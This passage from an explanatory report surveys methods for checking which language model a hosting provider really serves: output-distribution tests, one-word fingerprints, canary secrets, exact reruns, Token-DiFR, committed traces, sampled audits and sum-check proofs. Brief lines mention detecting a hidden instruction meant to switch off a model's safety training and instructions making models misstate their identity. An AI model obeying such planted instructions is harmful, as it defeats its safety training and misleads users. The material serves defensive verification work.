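| Gemma 2 9B at 8 bits | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank test is better at 4 bits, but for Mistral and Gemma at 8 bits it does no better than raising alarms at random. Bigger changes are easier to find. The test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 at detecting a hidden instruction meant to switch off a model's safety training.

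They also tried the test on commercial services. It rejected Llama 3.2 3B at the hosting companies Nebius and Novita in 96% and 99% of trials, but rarely rejected the same model on a different type of graphics chip. For Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, MMD rejected in every trial and the rank test in 19%. The cause was a missing space at the start of each answer, which could have led a verifier using MMD alone to accuse Hugging Face of substituting another model. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's rejection rate fell to 21%.

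### Fingerprints from one-word answers

Language models are bad at picking random numbers, and their biases differ from model to model. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, prompted models for a random number between 1 and 100. Qwen3-Max returned 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner collected such answers from 165 models on OpenRouter in July 2026, using ten questions (about numbers, colours, animals, cities and so on) in each of four languages. The survey of 326,047 answers cost $34.44.

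A model's fingerprint is the set of its 40 answer distributions. Bruckner compares two fingerprints by averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence across the questions. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. The average was typically 0.140 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.463 between answers from two different models.

A verifier accepts a service's claim if the service's distance from the reference is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold accepts fewer impostors but rejects more honest services. When the threshold was set so that the two error rates were equal, each was 7.3% with all 40 questions, 9.5% with 16 questions (about 240 queries), and 10.6% with eight questions (about 120 queries).

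These error rates would be too high to justify accusing a service after one test. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 services run the wrong model. At an error rate of 7.3%, the test would flag 93 of them, along with 66 of the 900 running the right one, so about two in five accusations would be false. The test makes more sense as a cheap way to choose services for closer examination.

The error rates also come from a fairly easy task. Bruckner's impostors were other models, not quantized versions of the claimed one, and the genuine samples came from the same providers as the reference samples. The test was worse at separating genuine from false claims when the reference came from a different provider. Of 34 pairs of providers that sold the same model, ten differed more than at least 5% of pairs of different models did. Bruckner stresses that updated weights, acknowledged quantization or caching could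 explain such gaps.

The most striking match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model. Their fingerprints were 0.141 apart, about the distance between two samples of a single model. This is a good reason to ask Writer about the model's origin, which a statistical match can't establish.

### What dishonest providers can get past

Cai and colleagues examined the available methods in 2025, after Model Equality Testing but before the rank test and the one-word fingerprints. They assumed a provider that tries to avoid detection. It might quantize the model, use a substitute model for only some requests, recognize well-known test questions, or withhold information that a test needs.

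One way to test a service is to train a classifier to recognize a model's writing style. In earlier research, such classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time. In later tests, they distinguished a model from its own 8-bit version with about 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. Asking the model what it is was no more reliable. Models usually named their family and developer, but they gave their size or precision correctly less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction often made them claim another identity.

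Benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers, also failed to distinguish full-precision models from quantized ones. Llama 3 70B scored 78.17% on a broad knowledge test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.84%. On a set of hard science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.21% against 29.55%. A large drop could expose a much weaker model, but a provider that does not disclose its temperature setting can attribute the drop to that setting.

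The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test detected 8-bit versions of the smaller model less than 20% of the time, even when every answer came from the quantized version. It did better on the larger model until Cai and colleagues mixed in answers from the original. When 20% of the answers came from the quantized version, the test flagged the service no more often than it would have flagged one running only the original model.

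The best results came from log probabilities, which some services return to show the probability the model assigned to each token. These are sensitive to small changes in the weights, although different hardware and software also shift them slightly. In March 2025, four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues listed, including Anthropic and Amazon Bedrock, did not return them. Other providers could avoid this check by no longer returning them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software-only method was both widely usable and reliable against a determined provider, and recommended attested hardware instead.

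The later tests do not clearly overturn that conclusion. The rank test makes audits harder to recognize and detects 4-bit substitutes more reliably, even when they are used only occasionally. But it still has trouble detecting 8-bit versions, and Zhu and colleagues did not try it against a provider that knows how it works. Bruckner argues that a provider cannot easily filter out everyday questions that a verifier can reword without limit, but leaves testing reworded questions to future work. One-word answers are also weak evidence of which model handles long requests, where a substitute would save the most money.

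| Test | Answers needed | Provider behaviour it assumes | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 200 to 250 | Treats test prompts like all others | 8-bit versions, occasional substitution |
| Zhu and colleagues | 100 | May mix models, but does not know the test | 8-bit versions of some models |
| Bruckner | 120 or more, one word each | Does not recognize the test questions | Untested on quantized versions, excludes hidden reasoning |

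So Cai and colleagues' conclusion still holds for a provider that quantizes mildly or adapts to the audit. But a test costing less than a dollar has a good chance of finding a large change by a provider that is careless or has made an honest mistake.

### Closed models

Gao's and Zhu's tests need a reference model that the verifier trusts, but a closed model's weights are secret, so no independent copy exists. A verifier can compare the service's current answers with its earlier ones, as Gao and colleagues suggest, but this can only reveal a change, so it would miss a substitute that the company had served from the first day.

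A reseller is easier to check, because the verifier can use the developer's own service as the reference. Bruckner compared GPT-4 on Microsoft's Azure with GPT-4 from OpenAI and found a distance of 0.392, which is closer to the typical distance between two different models than to the distance between two samples from the same model. Without the weights, outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft, OpenAI or neither was serving something other than the advertised model. The reference may also be unreliable if the developer is under suspicion, because the developer supplies it.

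Bruckner excluded models whose reasoning the customer cannot switch off, because a model that reasons first produces its answer by a different process than one that replies directly. The excluded models make up a growing part of the market and include some of the most expensive ones.

Some companies hide a model's reasoning but show a short summary of it. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, October 2026) proposes marking these summaries with a watermark, a statistical pattern that only someone with a secret key can detect. Before the service starts, a trusted auditor uses the key to choose a secret set of tokens for each model, about 30% of the vocabulary, and trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes summaries.

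To check a summary $s$ of $T$ tokens from a service that claims to run model $m$, the auditor counts the tokens that belong to $m$'s secret set and compares the count $C_m(s)$ with the usual count for genuine summaries:

$$Z_m(s) = \frac{C_m(s) - \mu_m(T)}{\sigma_m(T)}$$

Here $\mu_m(T)$ and $\sigma_m(T)$ are the average and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. Suppose genuine 200-token summaries contain 120 of these tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 10. A summary with only 70 is five standard deviations below the average, so the auditor would conclude it probably came from another model.

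Zhang and colleagues tested four small open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the method detected an average of 97.5% of substitutions on general questions and more than 99.9% on mathematics and programming. The best of three ordinary text classifiers, working from summaries without a watermark, detected 54% on general questions. The method nearly always detected 8-bit quantized versions of the larger models, but it detected the smallest model's 8-bit version 11% of the time on mathematics and 4% on programming.

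Substantially rewriting the summaries lowered the average detection rate on mathematics to 79%. In the worst case, the auditor accepted 63% of forged summaries. The watermark also covers only the summary, so the summary can pass even when a cheaper model writes the answer.

This method requires the provider's cooperation, so it is far from testing by outputs alone. The provider must let the auditor prepare each model in advance, and must run the add-on without being able to copy it. Zhang and colleagues assume that some protected arrangement makes this possible. A company that agreed to these conditions would probably be less of a concern than one that refused.

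### Auditing the token bill

Bruckner found an extreme case of hidden tokens, in which the service billed about 40 to 60 output tokens for a one-word answer from some flagship models and showed no reasoning. The customer could see at most a handful of these tokens. The rest may have been real computation, and Bruckner treats them only as unexplained.

For an open-weight reasoning model, the verifier could apply the same statistical approach to the bill, by running the prompts locally and comparing the lengths. The natural variation in length makes this slow. Suppose the standard deviation is half the average, and the provider adds 10% to every count. To detect this four times out of five at a 5% false-alarm rate, the verifier needs about

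$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \left(\frac{0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 \approx 392$$

calls to the service and as many local runs. For a closed model the verifier has no local runs to compare with, and the developer's own price list gives no help with how long the reasoning should have been. The hash-tree schemes described earlier do not close this gap. As things stand, a customer who pays for the hidden reasoning of a closed model has to take the number on trust.

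### Planting secrets in prompts

None of these tests can show whether anyone kept or read a prompt, though bait secrets known as canaries, which HD Moore's study used, sometimes can. Dragos published the study's results on November 19, 2026, according to Techno-Science.

The design could sometimes locate a leak as well as detect it. Moore sent identical requests to the same model through different resellers, each with its own secret, and watched which routes led to a theft, according to UA.News, citing Ars Technica. Thieves used some secrets even though the provider had rejected the request before the model ran, so Moore inferred that someone was copying the data where it entered the provider's systems. At least three hosting companies showed signs of a break-in. The thieves used some of the cloud keys within hours, tried to switch on AI models at the account holder's expense, and added their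 own users so they could get back in.

Other leaks required no break-in. Cybernews reports that several resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Some American hosting companies passed prompts to Chinese AI organizations, and one of the secret links appeared in a company's internal chat in China. Miller (2026) notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that one of the three providers OpenRouter removed apparently sold only private inference, which is supposed to prevent such leaks.

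The absence of an alarm is much weaker evidence. Suppose a provider leaks a fraction $f$ of its prompts, and whoever gets one uses the secret with probability $u$. The chance that $n$ canaries all stay silent is

$$(1 - fu)^n$$

With 1,000 canaries, a 1% leak rate and a 5% chance that a leaked secret is used, the verifier's chance of seeing nothing is $0.9995^{1000}$, or about 61%, even though around ten prompts would have leaked. More canaries help only if somebody uses the secrets. If a provider stores every prompt and nobody acts on one, $u$ is zero and the chance of seeing nothing is 100%, even with two million canaries.

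## Re-running the model and checking samples

A full node checks a block by repeating the computation, and a verifier can try the same with a language model. The verifier needs the weights, the prompt, the sampling settings and the random seed, the number from which a program derives all its random choices. It then runs Model M again and compares the tokens with the provider's. Re-execution can check a single answer, whereas tests based on outputs alone compare averages over many answers. But the tokens often differ even when the provider and verifier are both honest.

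### Why an honest rerun can differ

Computers store most fractions only approximately and round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions affects the total. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic,

$$(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001$$

$$0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6$$

A language model adds up thousands of products to get each of its intermediate numbers, and usually stores these numbers at 16 bits, where the rounding is much coarser. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each sum into pieces, computes them at the same time, and then combines the results. The split depends on the chip, the software, and the batch, which is the group of requests that the chip processes together. The size of the batch changes with how busy the service is, so the same prompt can produce slightly different numbers at different times.

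These errors are usually too small to matter. But if "blue" and "grey" have almost the same score as the next word, a tiny error can decide between them, and the model then continues from a different text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which the company Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt through a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero, so the program always picked the token with the highest score. The model still gave 80 different answers.

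In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced the causes of differences between runs in two widely used programs for running models. Repeated runs almost always agreed to the last bit when the type of chip, the software, the number format and the batch size stayed the same. The exception was one way of unpacking weights stored as integers, in which parallel parts of the chip add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. Most of what looks like randomness is therefore determined by conditions that the verifier doesn't know.

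### Making reruns exact

Developers can remove the effect of batch size by rewriting the small programs that run on the GPU, called kernels, so that they always add numbers in the same order. Thinking Machines Lab's batch-invariant kernels reduced throughput by about 20%, according to Cankaya, while DeepSeek itself reports minimal overhead for those in its V4 models. If other providers can match that, overhead will be a weak reason for refusing exact reruns.

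Cankaya showed that ordinary kernels will also do, provided that none of them adds numbers in a random order and that the provider records five things:

1. the type of chip
2. the exact weights, in the number format the service uses
3. how the provider divides the model among several chips
4. the versions of all the software, including any custom kernels
5. the batch size at each step

The first four rarely change, and the fifth is a single number per step. The content of the other requests in a batch never affected the result in Cankaya's tests, so the provider would not have to reveal other customers' prompts, though in some set-ups it would have to record their lengths.

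The verifier doesn't need the same chip either. Cankaya wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates every rounding step of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In a test on one part of Qwen3 4B, a small model, all 71 million intermediate numbers matched those from the real chip. Imitation is slow, but a verifier needs to check only a sample of the requests. Cankaya estimates that checking 3,200 requests a day on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token would take about three server processors for the arithmetic alone, and at least ten times as many when imitating the chip.

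An exact rerun gives a pass or fail, and makes rounding errors useful as evidence of which type of chip and software the provider used. Rounding errors can also reveal that a provider added an unreported request to a batch, because a different batch size often changes the rounding of the other requests. This sign is not reliable, since some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch-invariant kernels remove it altogether.

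The imitation program covers only NVIDIA chips and does not yet handle mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most of the leading models are of this type. The method also requires the provider to disclose a lot about its systems. Cankaya has in mind a treaty between rival states to limit AI development, which could require this disclosure, but an ordinary customer has much less leverage to demand it.

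### Tolerating the noise with a shared seed

Karvonen and colleagues accept that reruns will differ slightly and measure by how much. Their method, Token-DiFR, relies on the way most software draws tokens. The model gives each token $i$ a score $\ell_i$. The program adds random noise $g_i$ multiplied by the temperature $T$, and picks the token with the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i$$

The seed determines the noise, so a verifier who knows the seed can recreate it exactly. The check has five steps:

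1. The provider answers a prompt using a seed that the verifier knows.
2. The verifier feeds the prompt and the whole answer into its own copy of the model and gets the scores for every position at once. This is often three to five times faster than writing the answer token by token. One early difference also can't throw off the rest, because the verifier follows the provider's text.
3. The verifier recreates the noise from the seed and works out which token it would have picked at each position.
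4. It subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of its own pick. The difference is zero if the tokens are the same.
5. It caps very large differences, averages over many tokens, and compares the average with a threshold based on honest runs.

Suppose the temperature is 1. In the verifier's copy, "blue" has a score of 5.00 and noise of 0.30, for a total of 5.30, and "grey" has a score of 4.20 and noise of 1.08, for a total of 5.28. The verifier would have picked "blue". If the provider returned "grey", its total is only 0.02 below that of "blue", which rounding could easily explain. If the provider returned "green", with a total of 3.00, the difference is 2.30, which rounding is unlikely to explain.

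More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier, so a dishonest provider can change little without being detected. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with a provider that runs a 4-bit model and adjusts the temperature until its tokens are, on average, as likely as the genuine model's. This adjustment evaded a test that ignored the seed, but Token-DiFR detected it.

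The researchers report most results as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen batch of altered output scores higher than a randomly chosen honest batch. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Qwen3 30B, the hardest of their three models, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit weights with an AUC of 0.9993 from 300 tokens. That figure covers all possible thresholds; for only those with fewer than 1% false alarms, the value was 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.000 at 1,000.

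Smaller changes take more text to detect. The researchers needed up to 10,000 tokens to reliably detect that the provider was storing the model's working memory of the conversation at 8 bits. Even with that many tokens, the standard version of the test did not detect a rise in temperature from 1.0 to 1.1, because the honest runs came from two types of GPU and already differed from each other. With matching hardware, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect the rise.

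The threshold also depends on what the verifier counts as honest. One standard program for running Qwen3 30B, though unaltered, differed from another about as much as the 8-bit working memory did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main honest baseline. A verifier who included it would miss more quantization, but might otherwise accuse a provider that simply uses different software.

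A customer can use Token-DiFR on some services today by setting the temperature to zero, which removes the noise, so no seed is needed. In November 2025 the researchers sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that host Llama 3.1 8B. Groq's answers were close to those of the 16-bit reference model. SiliconFlow's resembled those of an 8-bit version, as the company advertised. Answers from Cerebras, DeepInfra and Hyperbolic differed more from the reference, but Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older template for formatting conversations, which probably explains much of their gap.

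A dishonest provider could pass a check run only at temperature zero by serving the genuine model only at that setting. To check normal traffic, the customer must be able to set the seed, and the verifier must know exactly how the provider turns that seed into the random noise used in sampling. Karvonen and colleagues therefore suggest that providers adopt a standard sampling method. They have not tested speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation by having a small model draft tokens that the large model accepts or rejects.

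### Fingerprints of the intermediate values

When the provider and the verifier pick the same token, Token-DiFR reveals almost nothing about the numbers that produced it. Activation-DiFR, from the same researchers, compares compressed versions of some of those numbers. At each token, a layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations, typically 4,096 or more. Sending them all would take too much data, so the provider multiplies the list by a random matrix that the verifier also knows, which shrinks it to, say, eight numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations and measures the distance between the two short lists. Such random matrices approximately preserve distances, so a large gap between the full lists is very likely to show up in the short ones.

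This method detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It matched the accuracy of TOPLOC, an earlier fingerprinting scheme, with 25% to 75% less data. It needs no shared seed, but the provider has to modify its software to record the fingerprints.

A matching fingerprint shows that the genuine model processed the text, but not that it wrote it. A provider could have a cheaper model write the answer, then run the genuine model over it once to produce correct fingerprints. Karvonen and colleagues argue that the provider would then have to do the computation it wanted to avoid. Their argument looks weaker given their own figures. A model can process finished text three to five times faster than it can write, so the provider would still save some computation.

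### Committing before the check

If the provider computes fingerprints only on request, it can cheat with even less computation by serving a substitute to everyone and running the genuine model only for the requests under examination. Commit-then-open schemes make this harder. With every answer, the provider publishes a commitment to a trace, a record of intermediate values from the computation, which it can't change afterward. The verifier then chooses positions at random, and the provider must open the trace there.

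*Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) applies this idea to features from a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that translates a model's activations into a very long list of numbers, most of them zero. For each token, the provider records the 32 largest features, puts them into a Merkle tree, and publishes the root with the answer. The verifier opens a few positions and scores them against a public library of features that the genuine model produced on 96 test prompts. The score is the average distance from the library's values, in units of normal variation.

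Liu set the threshold for Qwen3 1.7B at 1.509, the highest score in 112 honest runs. All 17 substitutes that Liu tried on three small models scored above the threshold for the model they imitated. The closest, a smaller Qwen model trained to imitate the genuine features, scored 4.19. The commitment added at most 2.1% to the running time when the provider processed 32 requests together, and 18.5% when it processed one at a time. Liu tested models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights, so it is not yet known whether the scheme works on the much larger models that providers have most reason to replace.

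The commitment prevents the provider from changing the trace later, but it does not prove that the trace came from the computation that produced the answer. A provider can serve a substitute model's answer, also run the genuine model, and commit to the genuine model's features. Liu acknowledges this and argues that it would take about as much computation as honest service, with 97% of the running time in one set-up.

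This matters for the paper's main comparison, in which an older method without prior commitments missed all 11 substitutes and Liu's caught all 11. The older method let attackers use the genuine model when questioned, while Liu's required them to commit to the substitute's features first. An attacker who ran the genuine model every time would have passed both. The advantage of committing first is that such an attacker has to run the genuine model on every request, not just the ones someone examines.

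Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use the trace differently. Their verifier recomputes small pieces of the model's arithmetic. A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values $a_i$ from the previous layer by its weights $w_{ij}$, adds up the results and applies a fixed function $\phi$:

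$$a_j = \phi\Big(\sum_i w_{ij}\, a_i\Big)$$

A trusted party first publishes a commitment to the genuine weights. For each answer, the provider uses a Merkle tree to commit to the values of all the neurons. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer, and the provider opens its value, its weights and all the values that feed into it. The verifier recomputes the sum, then randomly picks one of the neurons that supplied those values and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

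For example, if the weights are 0.5, −1 and 2 and the incoming values are 4, 1 and 0.5, the sum is $2 - 1 + 1 = 2$. If $\phi$ leaves positive numbers unchanged, the committed value should be 2, and a provider that committed to 2.7 fails the check.

The path has to run all the way from the answer to the prompt, because the researchers found that wrong models can mostly be detected in the later layers. Checking one random neuron in an early layer would often miss a wrong model. The prompt also gives the path a fixed end, since the provider can't change what the customer sent.

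Anchuri and colleagues report that this cuts the time to produce a proof from minutes, for full cryptographic methods, to milliseconds. The proofs are moderately larger because each step opens all of a neuron's weights and input values. For a neuron with 4,096 inputs, that is 4,096 weights and 4,096 values, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. A path of 100 such steps takes about 1.6 megabytes before adding any hashes.

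The guarantee covers a provider that runs a substantially different model and commits to that model's real trace. It does not cover detecting mild quantization, which barely changes the output. The researchers tried three ways of forging traces, on an image classifier and on Llama 2 7B, and the check detected every attempt. But they leave open whether the method can stop a provider that arbitrarily alters a language model's answer. If the provider falsifies a single neuron in a layer of 4,096, one random path has a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting it, so a 95% chance of catching it would take about 12,000 paths.

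Each opening also reveals some of the weights, so a verifier could collect more of the model with every check. The researchers suggest combining the method with zero-knowledge proofs if the weights must stay secret. They also describe a version with two competing servers, which assumes at least one is honest and resolves disagreements the way Arbitrum One does.

### How many answers to check

Whichever check the verifier uses, it can apply it to a random sample. If a provider alters a fraction $p$ of its answers and the check always recognizes an altered one, the probability of catching at least one in $k$ checks is

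$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

If a provider alters 1% of its answers, 100 checks have a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of catching at least one altered answer, and 300 checks have a 95% chance. These chances are the same whether the provider serves a million answers a day or a billion. If the provider alters a fraction $p$ of its answers, a 95% chance of catching at least one takes about $3/p$ checks, which is 3,000 checks when it alters one answer in 1,000.

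The sample must be random, and the provider must not know in advance which answers are in it. Real checks also miss some altered answers, so $p$, the share of answers altered, must be multiplied by the share of those that the check detects. If 1% of answers are altered and the check detects one in ten of them, the verifier needs about 3,000 checks instead of 300 for a 95% chance of detecting at least one.

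*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses this arithmetic to audit a provider that keeps its weights secret. The provider publishes a hash of the full-precision model. With each answer, it returns a commitment to a record of the model's choices, which takes up to about one kilobyte per token. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's, then identifies itself after receiving an answer and demands a proof.

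The provider then runs the full-precision model over the same answer, forcing it to make the recorded choices, and calculates how much the two sets of token probabilities differ at each step. The proof shows that the provider calculated this correctly with the committed model, without revealing the weights. Rounding alone rarely produces large gaps. For Llama 3 70B, the gap exceeded 0.1 at 0.017% of steps when the provider honestly used 16-bit weights, at 1.7% when it used 8-bit weights, and at 11% when it substituted the small 8B model.

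Guo and colleagues chose a very cautious threshold, because an audit of thousands of requests would otherwise flag honest providers. They estimate a false-alarm rate below one in 100,000 requests, extrapolating from a few thousand honest requests that triggered no alarms. At that threshold, the check detects at least 42% of answers from a substitute model, but sometimes only 1.3% of answers generated with 8-bit weights.

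The proposed audit makes 3,000 checks a day and rejects the provider if four or more raise an alarm. Its ability to catch cheating depends heavily on Guo and colleagues' assumption that a cheating provider alters at least 10% of its answers. At 10%, if the auditor recognizes only 1% of the altered answers it checks, it expects three alarms a day and has about a 35% chance of seeing at least four. A provider that kept this up for a month would almost certainly be rejected. If the provider used 8-bit weights for only 1% of its answers, however, the auditor would expect 0.3 alarms a day and have about a 0.8% chance of rejecting it within 30 days.

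In principle, the method can also check the bill for hidden reasoning, because the proof ties the token count to the steps the model took. The genuine model should assign low probability to invented tokens. Guo and colleagues support this with a mathematical argument but did not test it experimentally.

Recording the choices reduces throughput by 1% or less. A proof takes 400 to 900 times as long as the original answer, which is practical for a few thousand requests out of billions. According to the paper's abstract, the method works without trusted hardware, but the prototype produces its proofs inside an Intel TDX enclave, a type of trusted execution environment. Anyone relying on the prototype therefore has to trust Intel's hardware, although it does not need special GPUs. Replacing the enclave with a zero-knowledge proof would make each check require much more computation.

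### When cheating does not pay

An audit can deter a provider even if it misses most altered answers, as long as the penalty is large enough. Suppose a provider gains $g$ by altering an answer and pays a penalty $F$ if someone catches it, which happens with probability $q$. On average, cheating loses money if

$$qF > (1 - q)\,g \quad\text{or}\quad F > g\,\frac{1 - q}{q}$$

If an alteration saves the provider one cent and the auditor checks one answer in 10,000 with a perfect test, the penalty must be at least $100 per detected answer. If the test recognizes only 1.3% of altered answers, the minimum rises to about $7,700. Either sum is small for a large company, and lost customers could easily cost it more. The penalty must also be enforceable, through a contract, a court or a deposit the provider has made in advance.

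This reasoning fails for a single answer with a lot at stake. Suppose a bank asks Model M whether to approve a large loan, and the borrower offers the provider $1 million to change the answer. If one answer in 10,000 is checked, the penalty would have to exceed about $10 billion to deter the provider. The audit also does little to protect the bank, because its answer has a 99.99% chance of going unchecked. Guo and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that require extra computation from the provider, so their audit is aimed at providers that cheat to save money, not at sabotage. A customer who needs one important answer should have it checked before acting on it.

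### Who can check a secret model

With open weights, anyone who can rent enough hardware can be the verifier. With secret weights, the choice depends on the method.

| Method | What the verifier needs to know about the weights | What the provider must add |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rerun (Cankaya) | All of them | Seed, hardware and software details, batch sizes |
| Token-DiFR | All of them | A known seed and sampling method |
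| Activation-DiFR | All of them | A fingerprint with each answer |
| Feature trace (Liu) | A trusted library of the model's features | A commitment with each answer |
| Random path (Anchuri and colleagues) | The weights on the path | Commitments to the weights and to each trace |
| IMMACULATE (Guo and colleagues) | Only a hash | A commitment with each answer, proofs on request |

For the first three, the obvious verifier of a closed model is its own developer. The developer can rerun a sample of its own traffic to find faults like the ones Anthropic acknowledged in 2025, and it can check a cloud company that hosts its model under licence. But outsiders have to trust what the developer reports unless it lets an independent auditor use the weights, probably on the developer's premises.

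Liu's scheme depends on a library made with the genuine model. If the provider makes the library alone, it could use the substitute model from the start. Similarly, the published hash in IMMACULATE ties the provider to one set of weights, but customers can't tell whether those are the weights of the model they read about. An outside evaluator could help by running the same audit while testing the model. If the evaluator's answers and a customer's answers both pass against the same hash, the customer has good evidence that the provider hasn't swapped the model since the evaluation.

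Reruns also need the prompt. Auditors can write their own prompts, but a customer who wants a real answer checked has to show the verifier the prompt. Token-DiFR needs a record of only the prompt, the answer, the settings and the seed, which the customer can keep. IMMACULATE requires the provider to keep its record of the model's choices until the deadline for requesting an audit, which again conflicts with zero retention.

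## Cryptographic proofs that a given model produced a given answer

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular answer came from a given model, even if the model's weights are secret, and anyone can check the proof on an ordinary computer. Checking an answer by rerunning the model requires the weights, and a random audit gives little assurance about any one answer.

Such a proof supports a narrow claim: the weights behind this commitment, on this prompt, give this output under this arithmetic. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, which describes a proof system for open-weight models, writes the claim as

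$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the output, $W$ stands for the weights fixed by a public commitment, and $r$ is a random seed that the provider did not choose. $F$ is the exact procedure, including how it rounds each number. The verifier receives the proof and everything except $W$. A valid proof can establish the first four of the seven claims about Model M's answer (weights, precision, correct computation and sampling settings) if $F$ covers all four. Some systems leave out sampling.

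### Four properties of a proof system

A proof system consists of a program for the prover, which writes the proof, and a program for the verifier, which accepts or rejects it. Chen, Tang and Kang (2025), in *ZKTorch*, define the properties it needs:

- Completeness means that the verifier always accepts an honest proof. Without it, a provider could serve the right model and still fail the check.
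- Soundness means that a prover with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Chen and colleagues require the stronger "knowledge soundness", under which anyone who can produce a valid proof must also hold weights that make the claim true. Otherwise a provider might prove that suitable weights exist without having them.
- Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the claim is true. It prevents customers from reconstructing a secret model piece by piece. Sable lacks this property, and Solberg estimates that its proofs would leak a closed model's weights after about 20,000 of them.
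- Succinctness means that the proof is short and quick to check. Without it, the verifier might have to do as much work as the provider.

A SNARK is a succinct proof that has knowledge soundness and that the verifier can check without exchanging messages with the prover. A zkSNARK is a SNARK that is also zero knowledge. Validity rollups use SNARKs to check their state updates.

### Checking a matrix product without repeating it

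Most of the work in a language model is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. In the 1970s the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds found a quick way to check such a product. Suppose a provider claims that

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}}_{B} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}}_{C}$$

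The verifier picks two random numbers, say $v = (3, 5)$, and multiplies both sides by them. On the left, $Bv = (45, 61)$ and $A(Bv) = (167, 379)$. On the right, $Cv = (167, 379)$, so the claim passes. If the provider had put 51 in place of 50, the right side would have been $(167, 384)$ and the claim would have failed.

The check saves a lot of work on large matrices. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million, for three products of a matrix and a list of numbers.

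Proof systems calculate with remainders after division by a prime number $p$, which is 2,130,706,433 in Sable. If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the error goes undetected with a random $v$ with a probability of at most $1/p$. This is because, once the other numbers in $v$ are fixed, only one of the $p$ possible values for the number that multiplies the wrong entry makes the error in that row cancel out.

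The verifier must choose $v$ after the provider has fixed $C$. A provider who knew that $v$ would be $(3, 5)$ could change the bottom row of $C$ from 43 and 50 to 48 and 47, since $48 \times 3 + 47 \times 5$ is also 379. The verifier also needs $A$ and $B$, one of which contains the secret weights.

### The sum-check protocol

The sum-check protocol reduces a claim about a long sum to a claim about one random point, so the verifier no longer needs the whole matrices. It starts by turning each matrix into a formula. With rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, the formula for a 2-by-2 matrix $M$ is

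$$M(s,t) = (1-s)(1-t)M_{00} + (1-s)t\,M_{01} + s(1-t)M_{10} + st\,M_{11}$$

The formula gives the matrix's own entries when $s$ and $t$ are 0 or 1, and other values in between and beyond. For the product above, it follows that

$$C(s,t) = A(s,0)\,B(0,t) + A(s,1)\,B(1,t)$$

The protocol then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks random numbers, say $s = 2$ and $t = 3$. The prover claims that $C(2,3) = 100$.
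2. The prover sends the formula $g(k) = A(2,k)\,B(k,3)$, which works out as $2k^2 + 18k + 40$.
3. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100$.
4. The verifier picks another random number, say $k = 4$, and calculates $g(4) = 144$.
5. The verifier obtains $A(2,4) = 9$ and $B(4,3) = 16$ and checks that their product is 144.

A prover who had put 51 in $C$ would have to claim that $C(2,3) = 106$, and would need a different formula $g$ to match. Two different quadratic formulas agree at no more than two points, so a check at a random $k$ misses the false claim with probability at most $2/p$.

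For matrices with 4,096 columns, the sum has $2^{12}$ terms. The protocol takes 12 rounds, each halving the number of terms, and the prover sends three numbers per round. The chance of missing an error grows to $24/p$, about one in 89 million. That is too high for a security system, so Sable draws its random numbers from a much larger set, with about $2^{124}$ elements.

In the last step, the verifier gets $B(4,3)$ from the commitment to the weights. $A(2,4)$ depends on the output of the previous layer of the model, so it becomes the next claim to check, and the verifier works backward from the answer to the prompt. Unlike the random-path method of Anchuri and colleagues, sum-check almost always catches a single falsified number, because one wrong entry changes the value of the formula at nearly every random point.

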